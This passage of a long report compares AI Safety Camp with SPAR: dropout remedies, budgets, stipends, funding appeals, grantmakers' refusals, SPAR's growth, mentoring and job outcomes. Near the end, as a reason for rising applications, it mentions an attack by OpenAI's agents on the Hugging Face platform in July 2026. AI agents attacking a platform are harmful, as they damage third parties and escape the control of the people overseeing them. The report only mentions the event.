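The weekly call is the least time-consuming way to find out that someone has stopped working. In the illustrative team, it takes a tenth of the hours that remain after the departure. Apart Research also requires weekly progress forms. If each form takes 15 minutes, the illustrative team spends 14 more hours on them. That seems worthwhile for an organiser who monitors dozens of teams, but less so for a lead who already speaks to everyone each week.

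Dividing a project into separate tasks takes no extra time at the start, but the lead needs time at the end to combine the pieces into one paper. It also restricts what a team can study. Someone working on a mathematical argument, for example, can't hand one lemma to a stranger and forget about it. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* makes a related point about the camp's short, fixed length, which it says favours projects that look like engineering and discourages the "inherent flailing around" of conceptual work. Attrition makes this worse, because conceptual work is often the hardest kind to hand over.

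A lead can also recruit more people than the project needs. Of the 156 people accepted at AISC9, 108 (69%) remained at the end. At that rate, a lead who wants four members to finish has to accept six, the average number that leads chose for AISC10. In the illustration, a sixth person who stays for all 13 weeks adds 117 hours outside the calls, more than the 81 the team lost when one person left. But six people make 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, compared with ten for a team of five. The 16 people listed for the Autostructures project at AISC10 made 120 pairs. The lead also has to bring every extra person up to speed and, if nobody leaves, find useful work for all of them.

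People who can't promise ten hours can still help as external collaborators. AISC8 had 65 team members and 38 external collaborators. Karl von Wendt's team had five members and six external collaborators (AI Safety Camp, 2023). The team published a map of ways AI could become uncontrollable, followed by two detailed stories. A team lead can't count on external collaborators for anything essential, so they suit tasks like commenting on a draft.

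SPAR requires a report at the midpoint and another at the end, according to *Mentor*. The timetable for AISC11 had no midterm report. If four people each spend two hours on one, it takes eight hours of the team's time. A team that has drifted then has to admit it while there is still time to reduce the project's scope, and if the team later falls apart, whoever takes over has something to read. Of all these remedies, this one seems to offer the camp the most benefit for the time it takes. The main risk is that an inexperienced lead spends two weeks polishing the report.

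Co-working sprints, which teams used at AISC8, fit a team's hours into a few days without adding to the total. Four people working six hours a day over a weekend use 48 hours, more than the 40 they commit to in a normal week. They can settle in an afternoon what might take two weeks of messages, as long as everyone has the same weekend free and can manage the time difference. Meeting in person costs more, and a team with members on three continents would need a travel budget. According to AI Safety Camp's project summary, the plan for Ellen's AISC10 project on the limits of controlling AI included a day at a whiteboard with Anders Sandberg in Oxford or Stockholm, and possibly a longer weekend.

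Some leads protect against their own absence by sharing the job. Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris led an AISC11 project together, and the AI 2037 project had a lead and two co-leads. Co-leads have to spend time agreeing with each other, but if one falls ill, the other already knows the plan. In a work breakdown that AI Safety Camp posted, the lead of the YouTube project expected to pay an outside video editor, so the team wouldn't depend on a volunteer for a slow and specialised task.

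Money can give participants a more direct reason to stay. AI Safety Camp has called stipends a "commitment device". One training program with 14 in-person sessions instead had participants put down their own money. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that each of the program's 21 participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and the 19 who attended at least ten sessions and finished a project got 165 back. If the program kept the other two bonds, that 300 dollars covered the 285 it paid in bonuses.

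That is a completion rate of 90%, about the same as the best estimate for AISC9, which had no bond. With only 21 people and no comparison group, the bond's effect is unknown, and the people who agreed to pay it were probably more committed to begin with. A bond would suit AI Safety Camp badly because the camp tries to recruit in low-income countries, and an amount that is small for some participants would be a serious sum for others.

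The organisers could also check on teams themselves, but they have to be paid to do it. Before AISC10, AI Safety Camp gave donors two budgets. The cheaper one had $56,000 for organisers' salaries and no continuous support for teams once their projects had begun. The normal one had $126,000, and the extra $70,000 was meant to pay for that support as well as for evaluating the program and improving later editions.

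### AI coding tools

AI systems that write and run code can help volunteers who have few hours. At AISC11, Martin Leitgab wanted to measure and rank the preferences of language models, including goals that could bear on human extinction. He asked for people who were well-versed in Python. According to AI Safety Camp's listing, he encouraged members to use AI coding tools as long as they were open about it and delivered robust, tested solutions.

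There seem to be no published figures on how much time such tools save part-time research teams, but the illustrative team shows roughly what is possible. If 200 of its 504 hours would have gone into writing code and the tools halve that, the team saves 100 hours. If checking the results takes 40 of those, the remaining 60 don't quite replace the 81 project hours lost when one person left. Calls, reading and arguments about what to test take as long as before.

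The timing of a coding agent's work may help a team more than the total amount of work it does. A member with a day job can give the agent a task before work and check the result in the evening, so less of the project waits for the weekend. An agent could also help a teammate understand code written by a member who has left, which would make some departures less damaging.

However, beginners are poorly equipped to check the output. An experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, and a first-time researcher may not notice. A member who hands over all the coding also gets less practice at it, which is a loss in a program that people join to learn by doing. Leitgab's demand for tested code partly addresses the first problem, but someone on the team still has to know what to test for.

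## What the camp costs and why it struggles for money

Volunteers do most of the work at AI Safety Camp, so it costs very little to run, but the organisers have often struggled to raise even that amount.

The first camp, in Gran Canaria, cost €11,572 for 20 participants, or €579 each. This covered accommodation, food and everything else for ten days, at about €58 per person per day. The six organisers were volunteers. Donors gave about €2,000 more than the camp needed, and the organisers passed the surplus on to the second camp, in Prague.

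The costs below come from AI Safety Camp's statistics, which have no line for organisers' salaries.

| Edition | Format | Recorded costs | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | In person | €11,572 | €579 |
| AISC2 | In person | €14,762 | €547 |
| AISC3 | In person | About €20,986 | €750 |
| AISC4 | Online | $11,162 | $465 |
| AISC5 | Online | $10,191 | $463 |
| AISC6 | Online | $3,013, without stipends | $67 |
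| AISC7 | In person | About $24,320 | About $2,000 |
| AISC8 | Online | $31,433, of which $30,750 stipends | $383 |
| AISC9 | Online | $93,760, of which $93,600 stipends | About $770 |

The $383 for AISC8 is too low if only the 65 team members count as participants, so the organisers probably included the leads.

Moving online eliminated almost all of the camp's running costs. The organisers of AISC9 recorded only $160, for a video-meeting subscription. Nearly all the money an edition needs now goes to stipends for participants and salaries for organisers. In a discussion under AI Safety Camp's warning that AISC9 might be the last edition, an organiser put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant. This range fits budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants, and stipends account for most of the difference.

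### What each sum would buy

For AISC11, Ellen offered donors four versions of the camp. He expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier editions, and the table adds this money to the donations.

| Donations | With reserves | What the money pays for | Projects | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $36,000 | A basic income of $18,000 for each of two organisers, but no official edition | 10 | $3,600 |
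| $40,000 | $61,000 | Two salaries of $30,500 | 25 | $2,440 |
| $70,000 | $91,000 | A third organiser as well | 35 | $2,600 |
| $300,000 | $321,000 | Stipends as well | 40 | About $8,000 |

The $40,000 version is the smallest full edition and has the lowest cost per project. A third organiser would add ten projects for $30,000, or $3,000 each. The $15,000 version was meant mainly to keep the two organisers from taking other jobs until funding improved, and it is poor value if one counts only projects.

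The $61,000 that donors pay, or $2,440 a project, all goes to the two organisers' salaries, leaving nothing for software or teams' expenses. AI Safety Camp's final report on AISC10 listed about $1,000 for software and $2,000 for reimbursing teams.

Even the organisers' time is only partly covered. They had earlier valued their time at $7,000 a month each, so $30,500 pays for a little over four months. An edition takes nearly eight months, from the call for leads in September to the final presentations in April. An organiser could do the work part-time, but would need another source of income.

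The teams make the largest unpaid contribution. A team of four works about 560 hours on a project, so the organisers' salaries come to about $4.40 per hour of research. Paying the team even $20 an hour would add $11,200 per project, more than four times what donors spend on it. The camp looks very efficient to donors because most of what goes into a project is participants' unpaid work on evenings and weekends.

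AI Safety Camp wanted $126,000 for AISC12's basic costs, much more than the $61,000 for the smallest full version of AISC11. The allowance of $1,000 per project for tools and computing explains only part of the increase. If the number of projects stayed at 27, it would use at most $27,000 and leave $99,000. The $61,000 was probably the least the two organisers could live on, so it is a poor guide for donors to what an edition normally costs.

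### Who gets a stipend

Stipends would have been by far the largest item at AISC11. At $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, 40 leads and 120 team members would have cost $180,000, or about $196,000 with the 9% administration fee. A lead's stipend is for the entire program, as AI Safety Camp pointed out before AISC10. Ellen asked for $230,000, which left room for larger teams.

When money is short, the organisers pay stipends in a fixed order. For AISC10, Ellen set aside up to $36,000 for leads, who come first, and up to $28,000 for team members in low-income countries. Stipends for all the other team members would have cost up to $78,000 in total, which the camp didn't have.

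This order makes sense because a team can usually replace a member more easily than its lead, and $1,000 buys much more in Nairobi than in London. But it means an ordinary team member in a rich country should expect no money in most years, however much they need it.

Ellen gives two reasons for paying stipends. They help young researchers concentrate on the project instead of taking side jobs, and they act as a commitment device, making it harder to back out later. Stipends have to arrive early to replace income from a side job, but they give people more reason to stay if they are paid at the end, because someone paid in January loses nothing by leaving in February. In December 2024, AI Safety Camp was still asking for money for "next month's stipends", so it apparently planned to pay at least some of them near the start of AISC10. Stipends paid that early would keep people in the program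 mainly through a sense of obligation.

The attrition figures can't show whether stipends reduce dropout, because the only usable rate is from AISC9, which paid them.

Ellen also argued that stipends would reduce the organisers' workload and let them host 40 projects instead of 35, but he didn't explain how. Fewer dropouts might mean fewer teams in trouble, but someone would have to arrange payments to more than 150 people in many countries.

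At $3,000 a project, the $230,000 for stipends could instead pay organisers to support more than 70 additional projects. However, only 51 people applied to lead projects at AISC10, and the organisers rejected about two-fifths of them. Stipends may therefore be one of the few ways to spend a large donation on an edition of the camp once the organisers' salaries are covered.

### From grants to emergency appeals

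In 2021, money was not yet the camp's main problem. According to Ellen, it received $85,000 that year from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from SFP (probably Survival and Flourishing Projects, a sister program of the Survival and Flourishing Fund). This was a lot for a camp that had just run AISC5 for about $10,000.

Some of the next grant money came from FTX, and after the exchange collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case its creditors demanded the money back. In June 2023 they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linsefors decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

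For that edition, AISC9, the camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the fund had earmarked it for stipends, so the organisers could pay participants but not themselves.

Early in 2024, with AISC9 under way, the organisers announced that they had no savings left and would not run AISC10 without funding. A private donor had given €5,000, and five others had pledged $7,000 on Manifund. The camp needed another $21,000 to reach the $28,000 threshold and keep the pledges, so they asked Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks.

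The appeal eventually raised $65,500. Other private donors gave $7,500, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed $30,000 in speculation grants, which it makes before its main funding round. That summer, Ellen told donors that the organisers had found enough money to cover back pay, their AISC10 salaries, some stipends for people in low-income countries, and a trial organiser. This was probably Robert Kralisch, who joined for that edition.

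AI Safety Camp was short of money again by early 2025. It had raised $6,000 for AISC11 and needed $15,000 by 1 February. It warned that without the money, the organisers would probably move on to other work. One donor pledged $500, knowing that Manifund would collect it only if others pledged about $15,000.

The camp received 24 donations totalling $45,115, an average of about $1,900. This was only 15% of the $300,000 goal, but most of the goal was for stipends. Together with the reserves, the donations were enough to pay two organisers with about $5,000 left over, so AISC11 went ahead.

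### A few enthusiastic evaluators

The camp's largest recent grant came in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it no main grant the year before. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a $200,000 recommendation for AI Safety Camp. Of this, $110,000 was a promise to match other donations, and the fund had already awarded $20,000 as a speculation grant.

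The twelve evaluators in that round were divided into three groups called tracks. The three people in the Freedom Track recommended the entire $200,000. The six in the Main Track and the three in the Fairness Track recommended none of it, although this may only mean they preferred other uses for the money.

Two of the three had already praised the camp. Nell Watson had worked on projects over several editions and given $200 to Ellen's appeal for AISC11. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had called it "the gold standard for this type of thing" and said he would start there if he were to back a program for bringing people into the field. AI Safety Camp dates this endorsement to November 2024 and has put it at the top of later appeals.

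Mowshowitz's words are less informative than they sound because he was partly repeating the camp's reputation. He used the phrase "by all accounts" and wrote that everyone said the organisers were great. His later part in the $200,000 recommendation is more informative, because he could compare the camp with many other applications.

In this system, each evaluator estimates how useful more money would be to each applicant, and the fund combines their recommendations. This suits a project that a few evaluators strongly support and the rest are indifferent to. A grantmaker that relies on one person's recommendation would reject the same project most of the time.

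In the same round, the fund recommended $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research. The lab began as a camp project, according to Ariel Gil, who works there. Funders may find it easier to support a promising project that came out of the camp than to fund the camp itself.

### Matched donations and AISC12

The $110,000 match meant the organisers could now tell donors that every eligible dollar would bring in a second one. To get the match, donors had to let the fund contact them by email and confirm their gift. Like many applicants in that round, the organisers had requested or at least accepted matching, and the fund's system boosted the evaluations of applicants who did.

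Matching can mislead donors if the funder would have given the money anyway. AI Safety Camp said openly that the fund would otherwise hold the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. So each donated dollar did bring the camp a second dollar, but some other project would lose that money.

The first $20,000 in donations came from three gifts, two of them for stop/pause projects. That left $90,000 of matching money when the organisers began raising funds for AISC12. In late January 2026, with six weeks to go, Ellen's Manifund page for that edition still showed no money raised. A later AI Safety Camp appeal listed $50,000 of the match as remaining, which implies that donors had by then given about $60,000 and the fund had agreed to match it.

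Together that would be about $120,000, close to the $126,000 the organisers wanted for basic costs. But some of it was for AISC11, and the match ended on 31 March. The organisers don't seem to have published a final total. Since AISC12 appears to be going ahead, they must have raised enough to start, but probably not the $180,000 that would have lasted them longer.

### Why funders turned the camp down

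Oliver Habryka gave the most detailed public explanation of a refusal to fund the camp, in his assessment for the Long-Term Future Fund. He was unexcited by almost all of the planned leads and their research directions. He considered paying for just the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended no grant.

He did not regret the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But in the comment AI Safety Camp reposted, he argued that past results were no longer a good guide to future ones, because the leads were weaker and the format relied on them more. He put little weight on an evaluation by Arb Research, a consultancy the camp had hired, because it seemed to be based on the assumption that new editions would do as well as old ones.

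This is a reasonable way to judge a program that has changed its format. Participants' ratings for AISC8, the first edition with applicant-led projects, give it some support. Their average likelihood of recommending the camp to a friend was 7.6 out of 10, down from 8.7 at AISC6. But the score rose to 8.3 at AISC9 under the same format, so the format alone can't explain the fall. The ratings are also a better measure of how much people enjoyed the camp than of the quality of their research.

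Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. She wrote that many people in AI safety are unexcited by most of what others in the field do, and that the camp had always hosted a wide range of work. She guessed that the new format had led Habryka to judge the camp more by its projects, or that he didn't like that year's selection. She pointed out that he turned against funding the camp when money for AI safety was becoming scarce everywhere.

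Her last point is fair, since a grantmaker with less money has to refuse things it would once have supported. But it doesn't address Habryka's main complaint, which was that the leads had become worse. The organisers replied that opinions differ, but that would be true even if he were right.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave kinder feedback when it declined to make a main grant for AISC10. Ellen reported that one evaluator was "a big believer in this project" and wanted it to get a lot of support. The other feedback she reported was a general explanation that about 100 projects were competing for money and that funding had become tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the rationalist community. The fund put other applicants first, but this feedback doesn't suggest that it thought the camp was bad.

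Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, never gave the camp a full assessment. Ellen explained that its grant programs funded other things, such as university courses and people selected as highly talented. The camp sent one short application in early 2023, asking for money to replace the FTX funding, and Open Philanthropy turned it down. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build AGI. He stood by the criticism, but thought the way he made it probably hadn't helped.

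The variety of projects makes it harder to raise money for the camp. A commenter on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* relayed a complaint that the camp's scope was far too broad, and suggested letting donors choose which kind of work to fund. An organiser was reluctant because more than half of the organisers' time went on general communication and logistics, which benefit every project, and because separate funds could set the two streams against each other.

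The organisers later changed their minds and accepted earmarked gifts of at least $5,000. This seems wise, since donors disagree about the stop/pause projects. The original difficulty remains, though, because somebody still has to pay for the shared work.

### Refusals that lead to more refusals

Each refusal can make the next donor more suspicious. When the organisers said AISC9 might be the last edition, one critic estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. A year later, Austin Chen wrote that he was confused about why other donors weren't excited, and another donor called their lack of excitement a major question mark.

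This kind of caution makes sense for someone with no time to investigate, but they can easily count the same opinion twice. The organisers said that one evaluator had assessed them for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, so rejections from both funds could reflect a single person's judgement.

Lucius Bushnaq, the AISC6 participant who gave the €5,000 in 2024, thinks donors should ignore the usual funders. He wrote that the camp had faced scepticism since before its first edition, when most people told the founders that AI safety training programs were unnecessary. He thinks the funders have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. He exaggerates, because the Long-Term Future Fund did support earlier camps and Habryka was still happy with those grants. But he is right that a refusal is weak evidence unless donors know the reason for it.

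Bushnaq also wondered if the organisers were bad at fundraising. They partly agree, and have admitted spending little time meeting funders and explaining their views. Ellen told critics that he and Linsefors did not seek prestige. He likes the name "AI Safety Camp" because it sounds like a bootcamp and puts off applicants who want to be admired, though it may also put off some donors.

In 2024 a commenter suggested that former participants could pay for the camp instead, and the organisers answered that they had asked and received some donations. Several alumni also gave to the appeal for AISC11, mostly $50 to $200 each. People early in their careers can't easily give more, so small gifts don't mean that they valued the camp little. The donations are still limited evidence of the camp's value, since alumni who got nothing out of it had no reason to visit the appeal page.

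### Planning without knowing the budget

The camp has lost at least one member of staff because of money, the operations coordinator who left in 2023. But Linsefors told Chen that she had left because she was tired of organising. She said she loses inspiration after running the same event a few times, and carrying on becomes draining. She still thought the camp was great.

The appeal did not raise enough to replace her, falling about $25,000 short of the $70,000 that Ellen's budget required for a third organiser. When the match began, the organisers said they would start recruiting if donations for future salaries passed $40,000. In the meantime, Kralisch had to evaluate the research proposals for AISC11 without a third organiser's help.

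Grants can also arrive at the wrong time of year. The organisers call for project leads in early September, when they have to tell people whether to expect a stipend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists September as the expected month for publishing the results of its main round. Even a generous grant would then come too late for the organisers to hire someone before they start reviewing proposals. Someone who needed a stipend to lead a project might already have decided not to apply.

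The camp also has fewer likely funders than before. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have decided to step down and close it, although EA Funds has launched a new fund.

Ellen's last argument to donors was that keeping the camp running costs less than restarting it. He conceded that many other programs now train newcomers and that the field needs salaries and people who can manage organisations more than it needs training. But he argued that governments and other institutions might soon pay for much more AI safety work, and that a working camp could then supply people for it. If the organisers had left by then, others would have to build the camp from scratch.

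The camp's own history makes this less certain. In 2018 a handful of volunteers set up the first camp within a few months, and participants took over organising the second. A new group could probably do something similar, especially online, where it wouldn't have to find a hostel. It would take longer to replace organisers who have given feedback on well over 100 proposals and can tell project leads months ahead what is likely to go wrong.

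## SPAR and other remote programs led by experienced mentors

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, has much the same format as AI Safety Camp. The main difference is that its team leaders need more experience. SPAR typically wants mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS graduate. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, about five times as many as AISC11 had that season.

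### From student groups to Kairos

AI safety groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started SPAR as a program for students, probably in 2023. In an early call for advisers, SPAR reported 18 projects in its first wave, most of them on alignment. It hoped for more governance and engineering projects in the second. There were two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters.

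By summer 2024, SPAR had opened to non-students, and a small team outside the university groups was running it. agucova (2024) announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* on 5 November 2024 that a new nonprofit, Kairos, would run the program, starting with the spring 2025 round.

Kairos launched as a home for two existing programs. One was SPAR, then in its fifth iteration, and the other supported students who run university AI safety groups. Those groups are an obvious source of applicants for SPAR.

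The program has grown very quickly since then:

| Round | Projects | Mentees | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 46 | About 165 | Unclear |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 80 | More than 300 | Unclear |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | More than 400 | 2,400 |
| Autumn 2026 | Unclear | Well over 500 expected | 6,000 |

SPAR calls the newcomers on a team "mentees". The first mentee figure counts the distinct names that SPAR (2025) published for that round's closing event, so it probably leaves out anyone who dropped out early. The other mentee figures are round numbers from Kairos. Kairos (2026) also wrote that SPAR had quintupled in size. Growth from 165 to a little over 500 is only threefold, so Kairos was probably counting from an earlier, smaller round.

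SPAR said that it had not changed its standard for mentors between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, when the number of projects rose by about half. Its published wording did become stricter. SPAR invited graduate students in general in its autumn call, then added a requirement of late-doctoral experience in the spring. It may only have spelled out a standard it was already applying.

In 2018, the founders of AI Safety Camp expected to get little more than comments from experts. Eight years later, SPAR recruits well over 100 mentors a round to supervise newcomers for a few hours a week. They come from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the research institute RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute, although some take part in a personal capacity. Mentors are less scarce than they were, but 6,000 people apply for about 500 places, so most newcomers who want a mentor still won't get one.

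Some of the new mentors were recently mentees themselves. Ariana Azarbal, Juan Vazquez and Xavier Poncini appear as mentees in spring 2025 and as mentors a year later. People also move between SPAR and the camp. Shivam Raval, whose AISC10 team tested whether probes can detect deception, was a SPAR mentor in spring 2026. Joel Christoph was a SPAR mentee before he proposed the simulated market in training permits at AISC11.

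### From proposal to Demo Day

A SPAR round begins when mentors propose projects. Each project must fit into three months and have a clear theory of change for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The fields include technical safety, policy, strategy and security. SPAR added biosecurity in spring 2026. Biosecurity projects don't have to be only about AI, but they must have the potential to help against biological attacks that AI makes easier. Because the program is remote, it rarely accepts laboratory work.

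In spring 2026, SPAR counted about 58 projects on alignment, tests of dangerous behaviour and AI control, about 45 on policy and governance, and 21 on security. Smaller numbers covered the inner workings of models, biosecurity, the philosophy of AI and the welfare of AI systems. Many projects belong to more than one field.

SPAR advertises the projects and does the administration, and newcomers apply to the projects they like. The mentor writes the application questions, interviews people and makes the final choice, much as a project lead does at the camp. A mentor who likes none of the applicants can cancel the project without penalty. This makes it easy for a busy researcher to try mentoring, but applicants may spend an evening answering questions for a project that never starts.

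Mentees then work five to 20 hours a week, and mentors give two to ten. In older guidance, SPAR asks mentors to hold a weekly team meeting and to meet each mentee individually every week or two. A mentor with three mentees and two hours a week could spend an hour with the team and 20 minutes with each person, but would have no time left to read their work. A mentor with ten hours could also read drafts and review code.

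The camp requires its leads to give at least ten hours, which is the most SPAR expects of a mentor. So a newcomer will often get more time with a camp lead than with a SPAR mentor, but from someone who is still learning the field.

SPAR's *Program Overview* describes the required midterm and final reports as collaborative documents similar to informal research papers. It also describes a poster session where teams look at one another's work.

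The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference to which SPAR invites employers. In May 2025 it lasted four and a half hours on a Sunday, in a virtual venue where visitors walk an avatar between posters. It began with an hour of posters, followed by an hour of short talks and a 90-minute career fair. The eight organisations at the fair included METR, which measures what AI models can do, the interpretability company Goodfire, and MATS. SPAR also gave a $2,000 prize each for the best poster and the best talk.

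Demo Day gives mentees an audience with jobs to offer, which the camp's final presentations mostly don't. The fair was open to the public, so visitors could talk to recruiters without having finished a project, though those who had finished one had more to talk about.

### Getting a place

The chance of getting into SPAR depends a good deal on how many projects a person applies to. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives these rates for autumn 2025:

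| Projects applied to | Share accepted by at least one |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

Sending more applications improves the chance of getting a place, but people who send more appear to have a lower success rate per application. If a person has the same chance *p* with each of *n* applications, and mentors decide independently, the chance of at least one place is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Taking the middle of each range, the published rates imply that a single application succeeds about 9% of the time for people who send one or two, and about 5% for people who send more. People who apply widely probably include projects that fit them less well, or write each application more hurriedly. They may also differ from other applicants in ways unrelated to how many applications they send.

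The choice of project matters even more. The most popular one that autumn received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR's website marks projects with few applications, although SPAR warns that the mark attracts applicants. It also advises applicants to search for projects that require skills they already have, such as law or a particular programming tool, because mentors often want quite specific skills.

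This advice helps applicants but makes more work for mentors. Spring 2026 had about 18 applicants per project, counting each person once. If each had applied to four projects, a typical mentor would have received about 70 applications. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken almost six hours before the project started, which is about three weeks' work for a mentor who planned to give two hours a week.

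The overall acceptance rate has also fallen. If a little over 400 of the 2,400 applicants got places in spring 2026, the rate was about 17%, close to the 20% that Larkin repeats for part-time remote programs. For autumn 2026, 500 places for 6,000 applicants would mean a rate of about 8%, within the range Larkin repeats for selective full-time programs. At AISC10, 46% of applicants got a place.

Kairos thinks many of the new applications are weaker, but that the number of good ones has also risen, though more slowly. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Kairos is now automating much of its screening to handle the increase. SPAR turns away more than nine in ten applicants, and it tells them that it will reject some people who would have done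 well. The difference between an accepted and a rejected applicant can be small, and a different set of mentors chooses each time.

The strongest practical argument for keeping the camp is that these rejected applicants can still apply to it. SPAR's autumn mentees had already begun work by the time the camp opened to team members in November 2025. If this year's dates are similar, people SPAR turns down can apply to AISC12 a few weeks later.

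### Experienced researchers who are new to managing

SPAR's standard for mentors concerns research. Mentors don't need to have supervised anyone before, and SPAR offers guidance to those who haven't. A SPAR mentor can therefore be as new to running a team as a lead at AI Safety Camp.

*Retrospective* describes one mentor's experience of such a first attempt. The mentor had spent a year as a contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, then a month on an engineering course in London, where they developed a project on how language models plan. Recruiting four capable mentees was easy. It took a few hours of work on a plan and an application, followed by some interviews and offers.

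Managing them was harder. The mentor wanted to finish one result before starting the next, to avoid reaching the deadline with three experiments each 80% complete. But people working a few hours a week with little contact couldn't easily share a single experiment, and much of their time went to waste. Giving them parallel tasks helped, but then the mentor became the bottleneck, because mentees needed decisions about experimental design and the mentor kept avoiding the unpleasant questions, especially any that might mean throwing away weeks of work.

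The program's structure made this avoidance easier. The team had promised a deliverable in three months, and the mentor felt some pressure to include everyone's work in the final write-up, so changing direction would have meant leaving out a mentee's contribution. The mentor guessed the research would have been slightly better with more freedom, but thought SPAR was probably right to insist on a deliverable, because it has to judge plans in advance and protect mentees from bad experiences.

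In a second round, the mentor gave each mentee a separate line of work from the start, kept a closer eye on the next milestone, and was surprised by how much better it went. This is one person's account, and a favourable one overall, but a camp lead would recognise the difficulties, and the mentor's background wasn't so different from a camp lead's. If more experienced researchers also learn to manage by making these mistakes, the higher bar for mentors protects mentees from bad research questions much better than from bad management.

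An experienced mentor can also take on too many people. The spring 2025 projects shown at Demo Day had a median of three mentees, and six had only one. But one project, on value alignment in collective systems, listed 24 mentees and two mentors. SPAR had told mentors in that round to expect to spend two to 12 hours a week. If both mentors gave the full 12 and spent all of it on individual mentees, each mentee would get one hour a week. Another pair of mentors had 17 people on a study of economic risks and five more on a second project. SPAR advises mentors not to take more people than they can supervise, but it sets no strict limit.

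Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer or less experienced mentors. The camp's two organisers can't provide this kind of support for 27 teams.

### What a higher bar gains and what it shuts out

Two projects from early 2026 show the difference well, since both concerned international agreements to restrain AI.

At SPAR, Aaron Scher of MIRI proposed several projects on how countries could check that others were keeping such an agreement. One dealt with limiting the connections between groups of AI chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so if each group had only a slow link to the outside, combining several groups for one big training run would be hard. Others had already suggested, or at least named, the idea. Scher's mentees would work out how secure and effective it was and how to put it into practice. In a companion project, mentees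 would study whether simple additions such as video cameras could make existing chips trustworthy enough for verification.

Will Petillo's AISC11 team used a map of feedback loops to ask how governments might come to sign such an agreement.

Scher's question is much easier for a newcomer to make progress on. It concerns a single mechanism, and the mentor knows which objections people have already answered and which would be fatal to the idea. A mentee who finds a flaw has produced useful work, and somebody who works on verification full-time will read it. Petillo's question has no obvious end point. A map of feedback loops can always include one more, and it is hard to tell whether the finished map is right. With a weak lead, a team could easily spend three months on it and produce only a complicated diagram.

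But Scher's mechanism is useless until governments agree to something, and few established researchers specialise in how campaigners might get them to agree. If every project needs a mentor with a research record in its subject, projects will be limited to subjects people have already researched. That favours useful additions to existing work and makes it harder for a newcomer to start on a question the field has overlooked.

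SPAR projects can share the aim of stopping AI. Another of Scher's projects was about monitoring chip production during a halt in AI development. The work SPAR leaves out is mostly organising and protest. Its mentors are researchers and its mentees write reports, so a project to hand out flyers in San Francisco or train people in nonviolent resistance would be an odd fit.

The higher bar also excludes most early-career people who want to lead projects. Tristan Williams learned to run a project at AI Safety Camp, whereas SPAR gives that practice to people who are further along in their careers.

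This matters more than it used to if, as Kairos argued in April 2026, the field's largest gap is now in generalists, people who can start and run things, rather than in researchers. A camp lead writes a plan, recruits strangers and keeps them working for three months, which is closer to a generalist's job than what most SPAR mentees do. Kairos has set up a separate in-person residency for generalists.

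| | AISC11 | SPAR, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Project lead | Mentor |
| Minimum experience to lead research | A year of a doctorate, an earlier program or an internship | Usually that of a late doctoral student or MATS participant |
| Leader's hours a week | At least 10 | 2–10 |
| Member's hours a week | 10 | 5–20 |
| Length | 14 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Pay for members | Usually none | None |
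| Expected output | Whatever the lead names in the plan | Reports and a poster, often a paper |

The programs differ most in money for research. SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other expenses, 30 times what the camp planned to allow each project at AISC12. This can determine which experiments are possible for a team that wants to train models, but it makes no difference for a reading project or a policy paper.

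### Papers and jobs

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees among the authors. It also says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, have accepted some of the work. The claim is plausible, because mentors propose projects from their own research and so have good reason to finish the paper. But SPAR gives no count. Authors post preprints themselves, so "papers or preprints" includes work that no reviewer has accepted. A paper by an established mentor and four mentees also doesn't show how much the mentees contributed.

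Kairos reports that it identified around 80 people who got full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in one of its programs. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and people at Kairos then checked each case by hand. They counted a job only if they considered the organisation committed to AI safety or policy, which they describe as a relatively high bar.

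Kairos calls the number conservative, and as a count of people it probably is. The search will miss anyone with little public information online, and participants in the latest rounds have had little time to find work. In *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people. If both figures cover the same people, about 8% found such a job. The figures may cover different people, because the search used all the historical data on the programs, some of which probably predates Kairos.

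The 80 also come from all of Kairos's programs. Kairos doesn't say how many of them did SPAR, and someone who attended its workshops for university organisers may have been much closer to a job than a typical mentee. The count also doesn't show how many would have found the same job anyway. Kairos believes its programs were the main reason a large fraction of them got their jobs, since many had dealt with no other AI safety organisation and it surveys participants before and after. That is reasonable, but Kairos has an interest in the answer and seems to have had no comparison group.

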